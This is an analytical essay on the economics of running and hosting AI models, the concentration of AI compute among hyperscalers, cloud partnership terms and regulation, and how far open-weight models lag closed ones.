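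The minimum could rise if the cheapest hardware comes in larger units. Nvidia now sells racks in which 72 chips exchange data as fast as eight chips do in an ordinary server. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), which reports Artificial Analysis' first test of systems for running programming agents, found that these racks made better use of both chips and power. Nvidia says its latest rack costs up to ten times less per token than a server with eight H200 chips, but the H200 is an older chip, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the rack itself.

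Comparisons between chips of the same generation are less favourable to the racks. In SemiAnalysis's *Agentic Inference Costs*, the 72-chip rack is 54% more expensive per token than ordinary B200 servers at 50 tokens a second per user. At 200 tokens a second and with a different kind of workload, SemiAnalysis's *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the rack at $2.10 per million tokens and an ordinary B300 server at $1.41. These rankings may not last. SemiAnalysis also reports a lower cost per token for the rack at 103 tokens a second than at 50, which makes no sense unless the software or the set-up changed between tests. But even if racks turn out cheaper, a mid-sized host could buy several, since each costs about $1.5 million a year to own and run at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.31 per chip-hour.

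Hyperscalers also have a cost advantage from owning their chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that an H100 costs a hyperscaler $1.17 an hour to own. A host that rents the same chip for $2 an hour pays about 70% more, however well it fills its batches, and can close the gap only by buying its own chips on good terms.

### What independent hosts charge

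The evidence is patchy, but it mostly suggests that independent hosts can compete with hyperscalers at running open-weight models. In 2024 Fireworks, one such host, charged about $0.90 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B and $0.20 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Erdil calculated that these prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. A host with badly filled batches would have had to charge more or lose money.

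Prices for the later Llama 3.3 70B in January 2026 were similar. SoftwareSeni's *Inference Economics*, a company blog, lists $0.79 per million output tokens at Groq and $1.20 at Cerebras, which ran at a very fast 2,100 tokens a second. Both companies design their own chips, so their prices show that there is more than one way to run a model cheaply, but not how a hyperscaler's price for the same model would compare.

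Mid-sized hosts also have access to recent hardware. Converge Digest reports that Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI use Nvidia's Blackwell chips and have cited up to tenfold reductions in cost per token. In 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that profit margins at hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten were widening while their revenue grew very fast. This suggests that they don't have a serious cost disadvantage, although a shortage of capacity can make even an inefficient host profitable for a while.

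Hyperscalers do not necessarily pass their savings on to customers. *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster*, a study from the mid-sized cloud company Nebius, reports that Amazon's cloud cost customers up to 113% more than Nebius did at actual prices, in a comparison that included running models. With equal prices per chip-hour, the difference was only 9%. Nebius paid SemiAnalysis for the study, so the exact figures may be skewed in its favour.

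### Idle chips

All of these costs are for machines that have work to do. An owned chip costs nearly as much when idle as when busy, and demand for AI rises and falls with the working day. An office that uses its own server for 40 of the 168 hours in a week pays about four times as much per hour of use as one that uses it all the time.

An operator with many customers can keep its machines busy more easily, because random rises and falls in their demand partly cancel out. If demand from different customers varied independently, an operator with 100 times as many would see swings only a tenth as large relative to its average. A mid-sized operator gets almost as much of this benefit as a giant one. Daily peaks don't cancel out unless the customers live in different time zones.

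A company that also trains models can use its spare servers for training when demand is low. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that DeepSeek used 278 servers to answer requests at its peak but only 226.75 on average. At night it moved the spare servers to research and training. If they had stood idle, its cost per token would have been about 23% higher. A host that doesn't train models can't do this, though it could offer discounts to customers willing to wait for their results.

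### When running a model locally makes sense

A company with enough steady work can do without a host. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, who work for Lenovo, which sells servers, compared cloud prices for six open-weight models with the cost of running them on one server with eight B300 chips. They put the server's cost over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, at about $1 million. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of its capacity that the server must use to match the cloud price.

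| Model | Cloud price per million tokens | Own server at full load | Break-even load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 52% |

Even 4% of capacity is about 150 million tokens a day, far more than most small businesses need. The largest model's low break-even load also depends heavily on its price. Another model in the study, with only 27 billion parameters, had the same cloud price of $3.60 but cost slightly more to run. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that the cloud may be cheaper for light or irregular use. They don't list engineers' salaries among the costs, and including them would raise the break-even load further.

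Small models need less hardware and much smaller batches. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a study by the health technology company Winning Health, tested models of roughly 20 to 36 billion parameters on two A800 chips, using 2,993 medical requests. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48, one model's cost for the whole test fell from $0.89 to $0.34. Above 48 requests, answers became too slow for doctors to use comfortably. A hospital could plausibly keep 48 requests going during the day, and so get much of the benefit of batching without a hosting company.

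By one estimate, an owned A800 costs about $0.79 an hour, compared with $2.82 to $5.64 for a comparable chip in the cloud. At those prices, owning is cheaper for a hospital that uses its chips more than about 14% to 28% of the time. The real threshold is higher because the $0.79 leaves out the rest of the server, networking and staff. A hospital may also refuse to send patient records to another company, in which case it would have to run a model itself, if it could afford to, even if a host were cheaper.

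A single user can sometimes fill a batch alone. In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) had a large cloud model divide a question about a long document into many small tasks. A model with 8 billion parameters on the user's own machine worked through them in parallel and sent back only the useful answers. This cut the cost per question from $0.233 to $0.042, with local computing treated as free, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 70.9%. On its own, the small model got 44.4% of the questions right.

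## Who owns the computing capacity and on what terms others get it

Even the most efficient host needs chips. Premise 4, that few companies hold them, is true of ownership, since five companies own most of the world's AI compute. But four of the five also rent compute to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. The premise therefore supports the wider argument only if the owners can deny outsiders access, overcharge them or stop them from leaving.

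### Five owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

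Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI infers most of these figures from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre sales. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks whether the results fit each company's capital spending. It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data centre sales, Meta for about 13%, and Google and Amazon for about 9% each. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and Epoch AI counts all of those chips as belonging to the company that designed them.

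These in-house chips raise the five companies' share of compute considerably. The five own 71% of all compute but accounted for just over 55% of Nvidia's data centre sales. Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. The world total is about 20 million, and if Google's TPUs are excluded, the five companies' share falls to roughly 64%. A newcomer with enough money can buy from Nvidia but would need years to develop a chip like Google's.

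The upward trend is more certain than the exact level. An earlier version of Epoch AI's estimate showed a similar rise from a lower starting point, with the share going from about 60% to about two-thirds. The unit is also imperfect because it compares chips by peak arithmetic speed, while the cost of generating answers often depends on how fast a chip reads its memory.

The rise may have paused, though the evidence comes from a single quarter. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data centre sales to large cloud companies, a group that Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta. In the quarter ending January 2026, all five companies, including Meta, made up only slightly more than half, and Nvidia said that its other customers had led the growth.

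### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column lists the main owners of the machines.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
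| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the share is 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which relied on earlier and rougher figures, concludes that the five probably used less than half. Counting the machines on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might add 5 percentage points.

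Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. Epoch AI suggests it goes to smaller developers, hosts of open-weight models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Recommendation systems choose the posts and advertisements people see on a site like Instagram, and by outside estimates they took about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025.

The leading developers haven't used up the world's supply of computing capacity, but a newcomer can't rent all of what's left. Meta isn't a cloud company. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and that half includes running its own Gemini models for business customers. The 71% figure therefore overstates how much compute the five companies offer to outsiders, and it doesn't measure their share of the rental market.

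Owning the most compute also didn't guarantee the best models. Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in models for programming agents. Meta owned more than OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up. Anthropic's cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, but its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Model rankings change within months, and five developers are a small sample, but renting hasn't kept OpenAI or Anthropic from the frontier.

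### Landlord and tenant

Anthropic rents computing capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. By May 2026 it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, xAI's other data centre there. It pays up to $15 billion a year, which according to Epoch AI is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held more than half of xAI's computing power at the two sites.

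xAI agreed to supply a rival, which Korinek and Vipra feared an owner of computing capacity would refuse to do, but the price may well have been high. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, compared with the $2 an hour used in the examples above. The real price must be lower, because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. xAI may have agreed because it expected to earn more from renting the machines to Anthropic than from running its own models on them.

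The balance of bargaining power between a data centre's owner and an AI developer renting from it depends largely on each side's alternatives. In a shortage, the owner can soon find another tenant, while a developer without enough chips has to turn customers away or delay its next model. Tight supply favoured owners in 2026. Anthropic reportedly increased its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

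If chips became plentiful, the owners would be in the weaker position. Their machines lose value whether or not anyone uses them, and capital spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, according to Epoch AI. Long contracts pass some of this risk to the companies that rent the machines. Anthropic would still owe the owners hundreds of billions of dollars if its customers left. But a commitment that large is worth something to the owners only if Anthropic can pay, so they also need it to do well.

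Google is probably in the most comfortable position. It sells its own models and rents chips to Anthropic, which it partly owns, so it earns something whether a customer chooses Gemini or Claude. A developer that only rents chips earns nothing when a customer chooses a competitor's model. But it can move to newer chips when its contract ends, leaving the owner with the old ones.

### What the cloud partnerships contain

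The largest rental deals between cloud companies and AI developers have come with investments, and most of their terms are secret. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company and Anthropic to provide information. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cites press reports and company statements that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

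In return, the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. FTC staff call this "circular spending". For example, a cloud company might invest $4 billion in a developer that must spend $3 billion of it on the company's cloud. If providing that service costs the cloud company $1.5 billion, its net outlay is $4 billion − $3 billion + $1.5 billion = $2.5 billion. If the developer then fails and its shares become worthless, the cloud company loses $2.5 billion instead of $4 billion. The staff suggest that investors may use this arrangement partly to limit their losses.

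The cloud company makes this saving only if it has spare capacity. In a shortage, it could have rented the same machines to another customer for $3 billion. It forgoes that income by giving them to its partner, so the investment costs it the full $4 billion.

Circular spending can also shut out competing cloud companies. In the example, a competitor that could do the work for $2.4 billion cannot win it, because the developer has already promised the money to its investor. Anyone who looks only at the investor's accounts may also overestimate outside demand, since $3 billion of its cloud revenue began as its own cash. But the developer gets computing capacity that it might not otherwise have been able to afford, and in some deals it gets a discount.

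The investors also received shares in the developers and rights to part of their revenue. A revenue share works like a sales tax. If serving a customer costs the developer 50 cents for each dollar of sales, and it owes its investor 20 cents, it has 30 cents left for research instead of 50. An investor that sells its own models doesn't have to pay a revenue share on those sales.

The other terms varied between partnerships. FTC staff found that they included consultation rights, board seats, and exclusive or preferential treatment for the cloud company. Some agreements gave the cloud company access to the developer's intellectual property and to data on the developer's finances and model performance. Engineers from one company could work inside the other, and some partners planned to design chips together. The deals also left open the possibility of the cloud company eventually buying the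 whole developer.

FTC staff identified risks to watch in these terms. A cloud company might limit the computing capacity it offers to its partner's competitors. Contracts and technical differences might make it hard for the developer to change clouds. All three cloud companies also make their own models, so they might use what they learn from a partner to compete with it.

The study is good evidence of what the contracts contained, because the staff had documents that outsiders can't see. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because the staff didn't carry out a formal economic analysis or assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their confidential information ended in September 2024. They combined or anonymised some details, so readers can't always tell which partnership a term came from. A new administration took over within days of publication, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered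 the study's significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

### Looser partnerships since 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic now rent computing capacity from more companies than they did when the FTC collected its evidence. OpenAI once had to use Microsoft's cloud but has since also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI, it signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Amazon also offers OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers.

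Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its cloud and sells access to them. OpenAI no longer gets a share of that revenue following a major renegotiation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. By itself, this change favours Microsoft, but OpenAI may have gained more freedom or better terms elsewhere in the deal.

In April 2026, Anthropic signed deals to rent much more computing capacity from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave as a supplier. It already runs its models on chips made by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. This takes extra engineering, but it makes switching suppliers technically easier for Anthropic than for a developer whose software works on only one kind of chip. Anthropic may also come to own more of its machines. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU chips, planned to start selling them to outside customers, including Anthropic.

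This is mostly evidence against the idea that a cloud company can control a leading developer through its contracts, because both developers used their growth to bring in other suppliers. It is much weaker evidence about small developers, which can't offer a cloud company billions of dollars a year and whose investors may have more influence over where they rent.

### Lock-in among ordinary cloud customers

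Most businesses rent ordinary computers and storage from a cloud company, but only some also rent AI chips. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated this wider market and concluded in July 2025 that competition wasn't working well. According to the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each supplied 30–40% of basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google was third with 5–10%. AWS and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years, which suggests competitors weren't forcing their prices down.

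Fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud provider in a year, partly because providers charge egress fees for moving data out. At an assumed price of $0.08 per gigabyte, a company with 500 terabytes of records would pay $40,000 to move them elsewhere. The CMA found that such fees affect small customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their spending the most. Customers who switch also have to retrain their staff and rewrite software that relies on one cloud's features.

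Egress fees are a minor problem for someone who only wants to move an AI model. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, so moving them at the same price would cost about $54. Training data can be far larger, but for a big AI developer, the promise to spend billions with one provider is likely to matter much more than the cost of moving files.

The CMA objected to only some of the terms that keep customers with a cloud provider. Many large customers promise to spend a certain amount in exchange for a discount, but the CMA found that competitors could still profitably win business from them. Cloud companies also give away credits, which customers can spend only on that company's services. The three largest can afford more generous credits than their smaller competitors, but the CMA didn't think this was harming competition yet. It was more critical of Microsoft's software licences.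 Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for products such as Windows Server than it charged some of its own cloud customers.

These findings support premise 4 only indirectly. According to the CMA, only a few customers, mostly model developers, rented AI chips, and renting AI chips is no substitute for renting ordinary computers. AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much, and few customers chose a cloud for its AI, but the CMA expected AI to become more important. If it does, lock-in could spread to AI, because a bank that keeps its records on AWS has a good reason to use models that run there too.

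### What the UK regulator did next

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose rules tailored to each company. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided to rely for now on voluntary changes, which are listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). UK customers who leave AWS or Microsoft, or move even one service, can now take their data out free for at least 180 days, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. Both companies also promised to charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses side by side, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and Google's.

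The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed strategic market status for that software, and it must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). The day it made the proposal, it also said that AWS and Microsoft could do more to remove the remaining barriers to switching clouds and using several, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). In November it was still gathering evidence from developers about how easily they can switch, with replies due by 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

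Microsoft said in July 2025 that the inquiry's report "misses the mark again", according to Reuters (2025). In an account of its work with the regulator, updated in October, Amazon (2026) says that it keeps making it easier for customers to work across several environments, and that the range of AI services gives them "unprecedented freedom to choose".

Other people in the industry disagree about whether voluntary changes are enough. Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the approach was sensible and pragmatic and reduced the risk of a remedy with unintended consequences. But Mark Boost, who runs the small British cloud company Civo, expects arrangements outside the formal regime to have no real impact, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*.

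Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, object for a different reason. They consider abolishing egress fees harmless but unproductive, and would rather have lawmakers address how the largest companies bundle their products. The low rate of switching partly fits their view. A customer who gets free data transfer still has to pay engineers to rebuild its software, which may well cost more than the fee did.

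### The EU's gatekeeper decisions

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest digital platforms treat the businesses and people who depend on them. They are the first cloud services to come under the law, and the companies have six months to comply.

Neither AWS nor Azure met the usual numerical test in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which includes having 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites Bloomberg's explanation that individual users are hard to count because cloud companies mostly sign contracts with businesses. The European Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper after an investigation, and it opened one into each service in November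 2025.

The European Commission designated AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act because they are the two largest clouds in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades and have technical features that make it difficult for businesses to leave (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). It says large investments in AI services reinforce these advantages. The CMA had found little effect from AI in July 2025, but it looked mostly at customers' choices up to 2024, so the two regulators don't necessarily disagree.

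The companies will have to let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and switch between software services they use through the cloud. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. However, Kirkwood points out that few other provisions of the law were written with clouds in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law is suitable for regulating them.

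These rules could help a business that stores data on AWS and wants to use another company's AI with it. They do less for a company that wants to train a frontier model, because being free to move its data doesn't guarantee it a supply of chips.

### New landlords

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips for AI, shows that a company outside the big five can win the largest customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from it, and so does Meta, even though Meta is one of the biggest owners of computing capacity itself. Epoch AI reports that Meta signed large deals with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle starting in late 2025. The time CoreWeave needs to install a delivery of chips and start earning money from them fell from about three months in May 2025 to only weeks by the end of that year.

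The five hyperscalers leave 29% of the world's AI compute to everyone else. Chinese companies own about 5% and xAI about 3%, so roughly a fifth is left for all other owners, from new clouds to carmakers. Epoch AI doesn't have a complete breakdown of this group. Hyperscalers accounted for only about half of Nvidia's sales in the quarter ending January 2026. If that continues, this group's share should grow, although Google's and Amazon's own chips will tend to reduce it.

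New clouds such as CoreWeave compete with AWS and Microsoft much more for AI customers than for ordinary ones. A shop that needs a website and a database can't replace AWS with GPUs alone, so CoreWeave's growth does little to reduce the market power that the CMA found. The CMA also judged Microsoft, AWS and Google to be strong in AI computing and other providers to be significantly weaker.

New owners of computing capacity don't necessarily help small AI developers. When Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, a startup can't rent any of it. More owners give every developer more potential suppliers, but in a shortage the customer with the most money usually gets the chips.

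The new clouds may also depend on their supposed competitors. Telecompaper's *UK Weekly* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft withdrew as the main tenant of a data centre that Nscale, a newer cloud company, was planning in Essex. Nscale had learned that the site couldn't connect to the power grid until the 2030s. A young company can lose its biggest customer over one such delay, while a hyperscaler with data centres in many countries can put its chips somewhere else.

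## Open-weight models as a way round the advantage

A company that cannot afford to train a frontier model can download an open-weight model for free. This is the most direct challenge to premise 5, that outsiders have no adequate substitute for what the large companies own. The best free models are now only a few months behind the best paid ones. How good a substitute they are depends on how much that gap matters and on whether someone keeps funding new ones.

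### The memo about moats

According to Fortune (2023), Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued in an internal memo in early April 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. The memo leaked a month later, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, although they disagreed with it. Sernau had watched hobbyists and academics fine-tune LLaMA, Meta's language model, on laptops and single graphics cards within weeks of its parameters leaking that March. Researchers at Berkeley trained a model called Koala for $100, and more than half the time users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference.

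Sernau's point about secrecy held up best. He expected competitors to learn whatever Google knew, because researchers kept changing employers, and by late 2024 more than a dozen labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Google has also published the parameters of small models, the Gemma series, as he recommended.

He wrongly predicted that quick improvements to small models, with fewer than 20 billion parameters, would beat giant ones in the long run. The leading open-weight model of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

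Customers also kept paying for closed models, as Anthropic's revenue shows. This doesn't quite refute Sernau, who said that people wouldn't pay if free models were comparable in quality, because in 2023 they weren't comparable. On a scale where the best model of the time scores 100, SemiAnalysis gives Meta's Llama 2 a score of 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were within two points of each other on the same kind of scale. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory, wrote a reply to the memo that has proved more accurate. The laboratory accepted that the technical advantages of large companies were eroding but expected their advantages in business and resources to remain.

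### What the download includes

Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for its training or for the failed experiments before it. They can run the model themselves or pay any host that offers it, and switch hosts if the price rises. They can also fine-tune it cheaply. Nobody else can change or withdraw their copy, whereas the maker of a closed model can do both. Some licences limit what users may do, and Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 31B among the models with restricted use.

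Open-weight releases rarely include the training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires in its definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can therefore modify these models but can't rebuild them or check what went into them. Exceptions outside that group include a Swiss national model whose makers published the parameters, data and training code.

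Downloading an open-weight model doesn't entitle anyone to the next version. A hospital can fine-tune the model on its own records, but fine-tuning can't cheaply add what the model would have learned from a newer and larger pretraining run. To get those improvements, the hospital has to wait until a developer decides to release another model.

A company that runs an open-weight model also needs chips. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.5 terabytes, so it needs at least three servers with eight H100s each. At $2 per chip-hour, those 24 chips cost about $420,000 a year, whether ten people use the model or ten thousand. Smaller models need fewer chips but are weaker. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores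 23 points below.

In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common challenge with open models was high infrastructure or compute costs, named by 27%. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but this finding doesn't particularly help its case. It suggests that a free model often shifts the expense from training the model to running it, and the obvious remedy for a small company is to use a shared host.

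### How far behind they are

The usual way to measure the gap is to find how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from Moonshot, scored 337. The first closed model on public sale to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's parameters 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared, and the best closed model scored 368.

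The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Someone who can't use Chinese models, perhaps because of a government contract, therefore faces roughly twice the lag of someone who can.

The lag at release understates how far behind open models usually are. If open developers publish a better model every three months, and each one is two months behind when it appears, the lag grows from two months to five before the next release and averages three and a half.

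The estimated lag also depends on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points on Artificial Analysis's main index when Moonshot began selling access to it in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Because Fable 5.1 had never reached Kimi's level on that index, the lag would be shorter than Raschka's estimate.

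Other researchers have used much the same method on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's estimates, including one from October on cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with secret ones.

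| What the test measures | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 3 | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, best American open model | 6 | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI, July 2026 |
| Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 | AISI, July 2026 |
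| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | 7 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate is based on a few scores, reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, which falls between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). By then, the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, and a shift of two points could change the estimate by a month.

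### Why the lag differs between tasks

Part of the difference between scores on public and secret benchmarks may arise because developers, deliberately or not, train their models on questions like the public ones. This can happen with closed models too, but a developer has more reason to aim for a high published score if its reputation depends on it.

The gap also seems wider on long tasks. AISI found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. This is to be expected, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. But AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short-task result, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks its set-up slightly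 underestimates open models.

Open-weight models' results also vary by skill in Mozilla's comparison, which relies mostly on developers' own tests. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked first at building web pages and came within half a point of an OpenAI model at command-line work. At professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, meaning graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

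The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long. This may be why the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although AISI put it only a few months behind.

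Published lags are the minimum distance between open models and the best models in existence, because they are counted from the day a closed model goes on sale. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working for two months before releasing it, an outsider with Kimi K3.1 Pro in December was five months behind Anthropic's own engineers. Open developers also have unreleased models, but outsiders can't download them. The published figure is the right one for a business that just wants to match what its competitors can buy, but it is too low for a laboratory that hopes to compete with Anthropic at research.

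In *Prediction*, Dborin used the same kind of chart to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index also rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, though AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7. Open models are keeping up, but it is hard to find a steady trend towards zero lag.

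### Who pays for free models

Once anyone may copy a model, its developer can't earn much by selling copies. The money has to come from something else.

Alibaba charges customers for hosting its Qwen models on its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). Free models and rented computers are complements, so Downes's 2016 argument applies almost unchanged. It would also explain why Amazon publishes Ergo, though Amazon may have other reasons. Nvidia gains too, because open models could spread the use of AI and so raise chip sales (Shepard, Fortune, 2026).

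Moonshot has no large cloud. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that publishing a model's parameters lets such a company use capacity that others have built. American hosts can serve customers Moonshot can't, the model becomes better known, and Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and access. US export controls on chips make the strategy more attractive to Chinese developers, though Chan doesn't think they fully explain it.

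Moonshot also kept a short head start by selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the parameters. It charged the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Twelve days of sales can't pay for a frontier model, so Moonshot presumably expects many customers to stay with it afterwards or investors to value the attention.

How long outsiders can expect a company to keep releasing open models depends on its motive. A cloud company can afford to give models away as long as they bring in enough hosting revenue. A startup that publishes to become known has less reason to continue once it is famous.

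### When openness pays

Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice. In it, a developer sells access to an AI model and decides how much to disclose. Another company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for an application such as a programming assistant. In a second period, a newcomer offers a rival AI model at a low price, and the deployer chooses between the two.

Openness, written η, stands for everything that makes adaptation easier, from documentation to downloadable parameters. In the first period, building an application of quality Q costs the deployer

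cQ²/(1 + η)

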